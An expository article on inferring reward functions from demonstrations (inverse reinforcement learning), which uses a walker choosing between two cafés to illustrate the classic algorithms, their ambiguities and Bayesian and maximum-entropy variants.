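# Inferring reward functions from few and imperfect demonstrations

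## What reward inference is and what one would ask of it

Reward inference is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state, according to how desirable it is. A machine can then pursue that reward function. The evidence is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states, usually with the actions taken, by someone pursuing a goal or indicating one. Most work on the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000.

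Interest in such methods comes largely from the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand. For chess it is easy: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. But nobody knows offhand which function would get a robot to scramble an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, repeats this example. A machine that maximises a badly written reward may also do so in ways its designer never intended.

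### A walker and two cafés

Suppose a person leaves home each morning and walks to one of two cafés, one near and one far. The *state* is the walker's situation at a given moment, which here is just their location. An *action* is something the walker can do in that state, such as setting off for the far café. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The usual theory assumes that the next state depends on nothing else (the Markov property), so if rain slows the walk, the state must also include the weather. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

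The walker gets a reward r_N on reaching the near café and r_F on reaching the far one. The streets in between give no reward. The walker chooses once, on the doorstep, and does not turn back. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes t steps later by γ to the power t. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose the near café's reward comes immediately and the far café's comes two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near café is then worth r_N and the far one is worth 0.9² r_F, or 0.81 r_F.

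A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This walker goes to the far café 7 times in 10, so the policy on the doorstep assigns probability 0.7 to going to the far café and 0.3 to going to the near one.

That number is already hard to reconcile with maximising return. Someone who maximised return would go far every morning if 0.81 r_F exceeded r_N, that is, if r_F were more than about 1.23 times r_N. Mixing the two choices is optimal only if 0.81 r_F equals r_N exactly. So either the two cafés are worth exactly the same to this walker, or the walker is not just maximising the return from these two rewards, perhaps because of absent-mindedness or a reason that the observer cannot see.

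To infer the rewards from the walks, one has to assume a *behaviour model*, a mapping from reward functions to policies, and invert it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, list the common choices. The demonstrator may be optimal, optimal to within a fixed margin, optimal subject to constraints, or Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. A model closely related to the Boltzmann one adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The same ten walks yield different rewards under different models, and even under the correct model, many reward functions usually fit equally well.

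The discount factor is also an assumption, although researchers often treat it as known, as Rawat and Rust note. Its value greatly affects what we infer about the walker's preferences. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the far café would be worth only 0.25 r_F, and a walker who favoured it would have to like it more than four times as much as the near one.

### Why not just copy the policy?

Imitation learning, which means learning to act as the demonstrator does, need not involve a reward. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It is simple and often works, but it typically fails when small errors take the machine into states the demonstrator never visited. Its predictions are worse there, so it drifts further away.

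The main argument for inferring a reward is that it can remain useful when circumstances change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has a few expert routes to learn from. A cloned policy turns right where the expert did but has no guidance at junctions the expert never reached. A robot that has learned a preference for faster roads and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. The same is true in the café example. Let r_N be 1 and r_F be 1.3, so that the far café is worth 1.05 and is narrowly the better choice. If roadworks then lengthen the far route from two steps to four, its value drops to 0.66 × 1.3, about 0.85, and anyone who knows the rewards will go to the near café. A copied policy will still choose the far one 7 times in 10.

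An agent's body can change as well as its surroundings. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy the ant had learned by imitation failed completely, while an inferred reward let it learn to crawl instead. This is only one success, however. Lazzati and Metelli stress that reward functions that explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment, so an inferred reward may transfer poorly.

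A reward may also let the machine do better than the person it learned from. Suppose r_N is 1, r_F is 2, and the three near walks in ten are slips. The far café is worth 1.62, so a faithful copy of the walker earns 0.7 × 1.62 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.43 on average. Its *regret*, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, is 0.19. A machine that knew the rewards would choose the far café every time and have no regret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a 2007 result by Syed and Schapire that a learner can in some cases outperform its human demonstrator. Cloning only the best demonstrations can partly achieve this, but somebody has to score them. The improvement is real only if the near walks were slips. If the walker likes a change now and then, a machine that always chooses the far café ignores that preference.

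Others want the reward for its own sake. One of the two motives Ng and Russell gave in 2000 was to model how humans and animals learn; the other was to build agents that act well. Economists have long inferred preferences to predict what people would do under untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so past data provide almost no direct evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and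 scenery, and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### A checklist, and who wrote it

A comparison table in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) offers a convenient starting list of what a good method should be able to do. It covers standard IRL and four other families of methods. Meta-IRL first trains on demonstrations of many related tasks. In cooperative IRL (CIRL), a person and a machine play a game together, so the person may choose a demonstration because it is informative. Inverse planning here means an algorithm by Shah and colleagues (2019) that learns a behaviour model from tasks with known rewards and then inverts it. Supervised reward inference trains a network to go straight from behaviour to reward.

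| Demand | IRL | Meta-IRL | CIRL | Inverse planning | Supervised reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dataset of known rewards | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Few demonstrations of the new task | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| No simulator during inference | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| No action labels | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Continuous states and actions | yes | yes | in principle | no | yes |
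| Known suboptimality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Limited suboptimality | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Arbitrary behaviour | no | no | no | in principle | yes |

The last column is the authors' own method, and they drew up the table to compare it with the others. This affects which rows are included, though it does not make the entries wrong. The table has no rows for the total amount of training data, the resources needed to train a policy afterwards, or how well the reward carries over to a new environment. The entries also describe whole families of methods. A "yes" for IRL means that some IRL method has the capability, and quite possibly no single method has all of them. The classic maximum-entropy algorithm, for example, needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Some of the "no" entries are also too sweeping. The table gives IRL a "no" in the simulator row,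 but Rawat and Rust describe IRL estimators that work from recorded transitions alone, and Lazzati and Metelli estimate a reward from only an offline set of demonstrations.

The demand for few demonstrations needs the most care, because "few" can refer to the demonstrations of the new task alone or to all the demonstrations used, including those of other tasks. Few-shot inference means inferring the reward of a new task from one or a handful of demonstrations of *that* task. An observer who sees the walker on only ten mornings, seven of them far, cannot exclude a long-run frequency of one half: a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. If so little evidence is to suffice, the rest of the information must come from elsewhere, usually from other tasks. In their main robot experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues trained on 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, 128,000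 in all, before a new task needed only a few. This may be worthwhile for a manufacturer who can collect the data once and spread the cost over many users, but it doesn't help someone who has a handful of demonstrations and no data from other tasks.

In those experiments, each training task also came with 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. This is the dataset of known rewards in the top row of the table, the only demand that supervised reward inference fails. An equivalent dataset for the cafés would need many people's morning walks and reliable figures for how much each person likes each café. Such figures are easy to get in a simulator, where the experimenter sets the task. They hardly exist for what people want from their lives, though researchers can ask volunteers to carry out tasks with rewards fixed in advance and record what they do.

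A method that needs no action labels can learn from sequences of states or observations alone, such as a video. Sometimes the missing actions are easy to infer. If the walker arrives at the far café, the walker chose it. But if a policeman sometimes turns people back, a walker who arrives at the near café may not have chosen it. Even when action labels exist, they can be useless, because a robot cannot carry out the commands a person sends to their arm muscles.

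In the table, "continuous states" refers to problems whose states, and possibly actions, form an infinite set, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. *Tabular* methods, which store a separate number for every state, can handle these problems only by laying a grid over the states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten points per variable, a grid over seven joint angles has ten million states, and adding the seven joint speeds raises that to a hundred trillion. One sweep of the standard planning calculation takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of states, and IRL in its usual form has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward. Avoiding the grid requires approximation, typically with a neural network, which gives up the exact solution and many of the guarantees.

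### Three ways of having no simulator

"No simulator" can mean that nobody knows the transition probabilities. The standard formulation of IRL, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), assumes that the learner has the transition function and lacks only the reward. This assumption is harmless for the cafés, but no one can write down the transition function for traffic or for a hand manipulating cloth.

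It can also mean that there are no trial runs during inference. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most IRL algorithms repeatedly adjust the reward, adjust a policy to do well under it, and compare the result with the demonstrations. Adjusting the policy often means trying it out. Whether a method needs trial runs is separate from whether it needs to know the transition probabilities. Adversarial methods, which train a policy against a classifier that separates its behaviour from the demonstrator's, don't need the probabilities but do need new runs of the policy in every round. If the probabilities are known, one can compute the best policy without any runs.

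Lastly, "simulator-free" can mean that training a policy on the finished reward requires no trial runs. Researchers generally use the term more narrowly, for methods that need neither a model of the environment nor trial runs *while inferring the reward*. Schwarzer and colleagues infer a reward without a simulator and then train a policy on it for 5 million steps in the environment, or 10 million for the harder of their two tasks. Such runs take computing time in a simulated world, but they would be too dangerous on a street with pedestrians, because policies behave worst early in training. Simulator-free inference therefore does not by itself let a robot watch a demonstration once and then act.

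### Demonstrators who fall short

A suboptimal demonstrator earns less than the maximum possible reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) mention limited skill, limited resources and corrupted data as causes, and give the examples of uneven human raters who supervise language models and robot operators of mixed proficiency. The bottom three rows of the table show how much suboptimality a method can tolerate. A "yes" in those rows means that the inferred reward is at least Bayes-optimal, the best estimate on average that the demonstrations and prior knowledge allow.

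Suboptimality is *known* when the observer has the right behaviour model from the start. Suppose the observer knows that on six mornings in ten the walker is half asleep and picks a café at random. Random picks account for three far walks and three near ones. The other four walks, all far, show the walker's preference, so r_F is more than 1.23 times r_N, but the observer can't tell how much more.

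Kim and colleagues use a weaker kind of knowledge, an upper bound on how much return each demonstrator loses, without requiring an account of how the loss arises. With r_N at 1 and r_F at 2, the walker loses 0.19, as computed above. If we ignore their rescaling of all rewards to a common scale, a declared bound of 0.2 would allow this pair of rewards and a bound of 0.1 would exclude it. The weakness of this approach is that a bound set too tight may exclude the true reward.

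*Limited* suboptimality means that the observer does not know the behaviour model but can learn it from examples with known rewards, provided the model belongs to some restricted family. For example, the walker may overestimate the length of the far route by an unknown amount. If the neighbours make the same mistake and their tastes are known, the observer can work out the size of the mistake from their walks. Inverse planning works this way, and its family is the set of behaviours that a particular planner-like neural network can produce in a tabular problem.

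*Arbitrary* behaviour has no restriction on the family, and the demonstrator need not even be trying to earn the reward. The walker might stand on the doorstep and point. In the tests by Schwarzer and colleagues, a robot arm reaches for the mirror image of its goal, or moves towards where an object should go without picking it up.

"Arbitrary" still has two limits. First, the link between reward and behaviour has to be the same in the training examples as in the new task. The method fails if a person points at the café they like in one and at the café they dislike in the other. The demonstrator also can't still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* observes that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people assumes a policy that stays fixed over time, which excludes a newcomer who is still finding out where the coffee is better. Second, the behaviour has to carry information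 about the reward. A walker who always picks the café they like less is wrong every time, but their choices identify the goal perfectly because one can reverse them. If the walker tossed a coin each morning regardless of taste, a thousand mornings would add nothing to what the observer believed at the outset.

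## The first algorithms and the noisy demonstrator, from 2000

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, informally posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer has records of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and, where available, records of what the agent could perceive and a model of its surroundings. The first algorithms made the strong assumption that the agent behaved optimally, and much of the next decade's work went into loosening it.

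### When a known policy is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, which has finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the state. The observer knows all the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy.

Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let V be the list of values, where the value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from there. For each action a, let P_a be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes a. To save notation, relabel the actions so that the policy takes action 1 in every state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

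V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it would help. In every state, action 1 must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to, so P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The observer knows every term in the condition except R, which enters linearly. The condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve even when there are many.

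In the café example, the only choice is at the doorstep, where going near leads to a state worth r_N and going far leads to a street worth 0.81 r_F. For someone who always goes far, the condition is 0.81 r_F ≥ r_N. For the walker who goes far 7 times in 10, the inequality must hold in both directions, so 0.81 r_F = r_N, the exact tie described earlier. The same would be true of someone who went far 999 times in 1,000, because going near even once removes all evidence of a preference.

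### Too many answers

Even with a perfect demonstrator, the condition leaves too many candidate rewards. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the zero reward explains any behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best. In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every state's reward does not change it either.

A less obvious freedom is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state and a term for the far future that discounting shrinks to nothing. Suppose Φ is 1 on the first street of the far route and 0 elsewhere. The walker then gets an extra 0.9 for stepping into that street and loses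 1 on leaving it, one step later. Discounted to the doorstep, the loss is also 0.9, so the two cancel and the walker's behavior doesn't change.

Researchers can usually ignore differences in scale and shaping, because they never change the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these from a more harmful ambiguity, in which two rewards may match on every state in the demonstrations but lead to different actions in states the demonstrator never visited. More data from the same few states won't remove this ambiguity.

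The ambiguity also complicates testing, because two rewards can look quite different and be equivalent, or differ in a single state and lead to very different behaviour. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) therefore recommend computing the best policy for the inferred reward and measuring how far its value, under the true reward, differs from that of the demonstrator's policy. This works only in experiments where the researcher has set the true reward.

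Ng and Russell's own remedy was to choose among the candidates with what they called "natural heuristics". Of all the rewards that satisfy the condition, their linear program picks one that maximises

Σ_s (margin in state s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|, with every |R(s)| at most R_max.

The margin in a state is how much more value action 1 leads to than the next-best action does, so the first sum favours rewards that make the demonstrator's choices clearly better than the alternatives. The limit R_max stops the margin from growing without bound. The second sum, an L1 penalty, pushes most rewards to exactly zero, and a larger λ gives a simpler reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, presents both terms and compares the penalty to the regularisation used in supervised learning.

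The heuristics pick a single answer, but it can be one that the walks don't support. If someone always goes to the far café, the streets' rewards are held at zero and R_max is 1, the program maximises 0.81 r_F − r_N − λ(|r_F| + |r_N|). The answer is r_F = 1 and r_N = −1 if λ is below 0.81, r_F = 0 and r_N = −1 if λ is between 0.81 and 1, and zero for both if λ is above 1. No value of λ gives the near café a positive reward, although the person may well like both cafés and nothing in the walks shows that the near one is unpleasant.

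Ng and Russell also gave a version for an observer who sees only sampled trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and repeatedly compares the demonstrator with a growing set of computed policies. This version led to the first method with a guarantee about the number of demonstrations.

### Matching averages

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aim only to perform as well as the demonstrator, not to find the true reward. They describe each state s by k features, each between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane, and another might be 1 during a collision. They assume the true reward is w · φ(s), a weighted sum of the features φ(s) with unknown weights w whose absolute values add to at most 1.

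The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the list of *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. The observer can estimate the demonstrator's list, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations, which need to record only states, not actions. If a policy's list is within a distance ε of μ_E, its return differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε, whatever the true weights are. The observer can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the demonstrator's reward function.

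The algorithm finds such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

In step 4, the algorithm has to solve a full planning problem every round. At the end, the designer can inspect the collected policies and choose one, or the machine can mix several at random so that the mixture's feature expectations lie within ε of μ_E. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

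The algorithm takes two rounds on the café example. Let the features mark arrival at each café. The walker's discounted averages are 0.3 for the near café and 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.567 for the far one. Start from the policy "always near", with averages 1 and 0. Subtracting these from the walker's averages and scaling to unit length gives weights of about −0.78 for the near café and 0.63 for the far one. The best policy for these weights is "always far", with averages 0 and 0.81. Mixing the two policies in proportions 0.3 and 0.7 reproduces the walker's averages exactly, so the algorithm stops. The weights again give the near café a negative reward, but Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the policy and explicitly excludes the weights.

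For the number of demonstrated trajectories m, they proved that it suffices to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, to keep all k averages accurate at once. Since rewards are at most 1 in size, no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), and ε(1 − γ) is the permitted shortfall as a fraction of that maximum. With a shortfall of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, two features require 400 × ln 80, or about 1,750 trajectories. Fifteen features require about 19,200, and 64 require about 100,000. Halving the shortfall quadruples each figure. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula at all, so a larger world requires no more demonstrations if the features stay the same.

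In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which gave rewards. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time. A handful of trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's return, many fewer than three methods that copied the expert directly needed. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm recognisably imitated every style from that single trajectory. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator's average for the collision feature was 0.117 and the learned policy's was 0.133, but the learned policy kept to the middle lane 32 per cent of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 47. There was no true reward to score these drives against, and the experimenters chose each policy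 by inspection after 30 rounds. Their proof bounds the number of rounds at about 56,000 for 64 features and a shortfall of 0.1.

The method needs few demonstrations, but it requires a planner, a model of the world, and a designer who knows which features matter. If the true reward includes something the features leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omission. With suitable features, the method could learn difficult tasks, and Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features.

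Matching averages also means that the learner earns the same reward as the demonstrator, including any loss from the demonstrator's mistakes. If μ(π) equals μ_E, then w · μ(π) equals w · μ_E for every w, including the true one. In the café example with r_N = 1 and r_F = 2, the matched mixture earns 1.43 and has the same regret as the walker, 0.19. A designer can avoid this regret by picking "always far" from the collection, but must already know that the near walks were slips.

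Doing better than the demonstrator requires outside knowledge. Syed and Schapire's 2007 method assumes that no feature has a negative weight. It treats the problem as a game between a learner, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the reward least favourable to the learner. Suppose a walker goes to the far café on 70 mornings in 100, the near one on 20, and neither on the other 10. Going far on 75 and near on 25 gives more of both features, so it is better under every reward the assumption allows. The original walker always reaches one of the cafés, so going to one more often would mean going to the other less, and the method offers no improvement.

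### Slack for mistakes

In 2006 Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *Maximum Margin Planning*, treated imitation as a prediction problem in which the thing to predict is an entire policy. Each demonstration i may come from a different world, with its own map and its own transition probabilities, but all of them share one set of weights. Under those weights, the demonstrated behaviour should beat every alternative by a margin, and the margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. This difference is the *loss*. Because no weights may achieve this for every demonstration, each one gets a *slack variable* ζ_i, which measures how far it falls short:

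w · f_i + ζ_i ≥ w · f + L_i(f) for every alternative f,

where f_i lists the feature totals of the demonstration, f those of the alternative and L_i(f) the loss. The method minimises the average slack plus a penalty on large weights. It does so by small steps, each of which solves a planning problem with a bonus for deviating from the demonstration and then moves the weights away from that solution and towards the demonstrated features.

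A slip now adds a penalty instead of ruling out every informative answer. Let d = 0.81 r_F − r_N be the advantage of the far café, and let the loss be 1 for ending up in the wrong café. Each far walk needs slack of 1 − d and each near walk needs 1 + d, with negative values counted as zero. With seven far walks and three near ones, the average slack is 1 − 0.4d for d between −1 and 1, and it rises once d exceeds 1. The average is therefore smallest at d = 1, which is the solution if the penalty on weights is light.

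The method would also give d = 1 if nine walks in ten were to the far café, or if only six were. It detects which café the walker usually prefers, but the strength of the preference comes from the loss that the designer chose. This may not matter much for reproducing a route. But the method leaves out how often the walker chooses differently, which is the most useful part of the evidence for weighing the café against other things the walker wants.

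### Mistakes with probabilities

Bayesian IRL uses those frequencies. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior beliefs about the reward with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. In the usual form of the model, the probability of action a in state s is

exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, and its inverse 1/β is the *temperature*. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows they approach strict optimality. Multiplying the probabilities of all demonstrated actions gives the likelihood of a reward. Bayes' rule then multiplies that by the prior and rescales the result, which gives a posterior distribution over rewards.

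For the cafés at temperature 1, the odds of going far are exp(0.81 r_F − r_N). The observed odds are 7 to 3. Setting r_N = 1, the best-fitting reward satisfies

0.81 r_F − 1 = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, so r_F ≈ 2.28.

Under strict optimality, the same ten walks implied only a tie between the two choices, but with a noisy demonstrator they indicate that the walker likes the far café more than twice as much as the near one. Ten walks still leave much open. The 95 per cent interval for the long-run frequency, from about 0.35 to 0.93, corresponds to values of r_F from roughly 0.5 to 4.5. The zero reward also loses its privileged position, since it predicts even odds and makes these walks less than half as likely as the best-fitting reward does.

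The figure 2.28 depends on the temperature, which cannot be inferred from the walks. At temperature 0.5, r_F would be 1.76, and at temperature 2 it would be 3.33.

A posterior distribution shows this uncertainty. Suppose r_F is equally likely beforehand to be 1, 2 or 3, and r_N and the temperature are both 1. The probabilities of going far are then 0.45, 0.65 and 0.81, respectively. After the ten walks, the posterior probabilities of the three values are about 0.15, 0.48 and 0.37, and the posterior mean of r_F is 2.22.

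Ramachandran and Amir showed that a machine maximising its expected return can plan with the posterior mean reward and ignore the rest of the distribution. This works because the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. The return is each state's reward multiplied by its discounted number of visits, summed over all states, so averaging it over many possible rewards gives the same number as computing it once with the average reward. Here the far café is worth 0.81 × 2.22, or 1.80, against 1 for the near one, so the machine should always choose the far one. The rest of the distribution matters when someone wants to avoid bad outcomes or has to decide which demonstration to ask for next.

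Bayesian IRL is computationally demanding. Ramachandran and Amir explored the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk from one candidate reward to another. Q* depends on the reward, so evaluating new candidates means solving planning problems repeatedly. As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had been shown to work only in relatively simple environments, such as small ones with finitely many states.

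### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar behaviour model in 2008 from a different starting point. Many policies and many rewards can match the demonstrator's feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Such a distribution matches the averages and assumes as little as possible beyond them. If actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

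P(τ) ∝ exp(w · φ(τ)),

where φ(τ) lists the discounted feature totals along the trajectory τ. The probability of a trajectory thus grows exponentially with its return. Two trajectories with the same return are equally likely, and a poor one is improbable without being impossible.

The weights that satisfy the matching constraint are also the ones that make the demonstrations most likely. The slope of the average log-likelihood is

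(demonstrator's feature averages) − (feature averages the current weights predict).

The algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts, lowers the others, and repeats. With linear rewards the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Each step computes the predicted feature averages by dynamic programming over the whole model of the world. This is feasible for some large problems. Ziebart and colleagues inferred drivers' route preferences on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. Later methods replaced the linear reward with a neural network and the exact calculation with sampling.

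For the cafés, the procedure starts with both rewards at zero. The model then predicts even odds, but the walker chooses the far café 7 times in 10, so the first step raises r_F and lowers r_N. The procedure settles at r_N = −0.51 and r_F = 0.41. These rewards fit the walks as well as the earlier pair, r_N = 1 and r_F = 2.28, because both pairs give the same difference of 0.85 between the cafés' values at the doorstep. If roadworks stretched the far route from two steps to ten, the far café's value would fall to 0.35 r_F. Under the new pair, the far café would be worth 0.14 and the near one −0.51, so the far café would still be the best choice. Under the earlier pair, the far café would be worth 0.80 and the near one 1, so the near café would be the best choice. More walks observed before the roadworks would not show which pair is right.

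In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains in models of this kind. At temperature 1, the reward log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] produces the policy π for any function v of the state, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. Fixing the temperature settles the scale and excludes the zero reward unless the demonstrator acts at random, but v can still be chosen freely, which is potential shaping in another form. One response, which researchers developed from 2021, is to keep all the rewards that fit.

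### Entropy without a taste for gambling

The 2008 method has a flaw when actions have uncertain outcomes. The entropy of a trajectory comes partly from the agent's choices and partly from chance events in the world, so maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. Suppose both cafés are worth the same, but a crowd in the far one pushes the walker at random to one of two equally good tables. Entropy is highest when the three possible trajectories are equally likely, so the crowd alone leads the model to predict that the walker will choose the far café two times in three.

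Ziebart and colleagues' later version, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at that moment. In the crowded café it restores even odds. When nothing is left to chance, the two versions agree. Gleave and Toyer derive the method by maximising the causal entropy subject to the matching of feature averages. The standard technique for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint, and here the multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. The resulting policy obeys

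π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b),

and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V over the next states. This is almost the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL. The difference is that Q* assumes optimal behaviour after the current action, while the causal-entropy Q assumes that the agent will go on choosing at random in the same way. With only one choice to make, as on the doorstep, the two coincide.

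The maximum-entropy policy matches the demonstrator's averages, so it earns only the demonstrator's return. A machine that fully optimises the inferred reward can do better. With r_N = 1 and r_F = 2.28, the walker earns 1.59 on average and a machine that always goes far earns 1.85. As before, this is an improvement only if the near walks were slips, which is how Gleave and Toyer interpret the randomness. If the entropy bonus represents a preference for variety, the mixture of 7 and 3 is already ideal.

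Economists derived the same probabilities by assuming, as Rawat and Rust explain, that the decision maker sees part of the situation that the observer does not, such as an urgent errand near one of the cafés. Each choice is then optimal and only appears random to the observer. If these hidden influences follow the distribution that yields the Boltzmann formula, have an average of zero and count towards the walker's welfare, the walker's own choices are worth about 2.20 a morning. A machine that always went far would reduce this to 1.85. The same data and equation therefore support overruling the walker if the deviations are mistakes, but not if they reflect these hidden influences. The true deviations may not fit any of these explanations, and later theorems quantify the loss from assuming the wrong one.

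### Bayesian inference without repeated planning

The obstacle that had confined Bayesian IRL to small problems was the need to plan afresh for each candidate reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to optimal values Q* requires solving a planning problem, but going from values to rewards takes one subtraction:

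R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max_b Q*(s′, b)].

If the far café is worth 2.28 and the street just before it 2.05, the street's own reward is 2.05 − 0.9 × 2.28, or about zero. Their method therefore infers a distribution over Q* and computes the distribution over rewards from it. Some of the same researchers had used this approach in 2024 with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which was still slow in many dimensions. The new method uses *variational inference*, which assumes that the posterior has a convenient shape, here a joint Gaussian, and adjusts its parameters to fit the demonstrations while staying close to the prior. A neural network outputs the mean and spread of each value and how strongly different values vary together.

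The Gaussian shape requires approximation, because the largest of several Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues combine the actions' values two at a time, using a 1961 formula for the mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussian quantities. An earlier variational method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021) also avoided repeated planning, but it kept only a single estimate of Q* and so understated how uncertain the reward was. With a full distribution, a machine can choose cautious policies and identify which starting point for the next demonstration would be most informative.

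Bajgar and colleagues report strong results on grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games. Their method is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels, though it still assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a fixed β. It can run on expert demonstrations alone, but the posterior is then trained only on states the expert visited, and uncertainty is most useful in the other states. They therefore recommend adding data from trial runs of the policy being learned or from existing non-expert trajectories.

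## Continuous states and doing without a simulator, from 2010

Most methods of the 2000s repeat the computationally demanding step of planning over the whole model of the world for each candidate reward. This takes a line of arithmetic for a walker with two cafés, but it is usually impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. From about 2010, researchers looked for ways to infer a reward without this step.

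### Where planning gets stuck

Written out in full, the earlier maximum entropy formula for the probability of a trajectory is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the trajectory's return. The *normalising constant* Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. With r_N = 1 and r_F = 2, Z for the walker is e¹ + e^1.62, or 7.77, and the probability of going far is 5.05/7.77, or 0.65. The learner can't leave Z out. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is R(τ) − ln Z, and without the second term any demonstration would look more likely if all rewards went up together.

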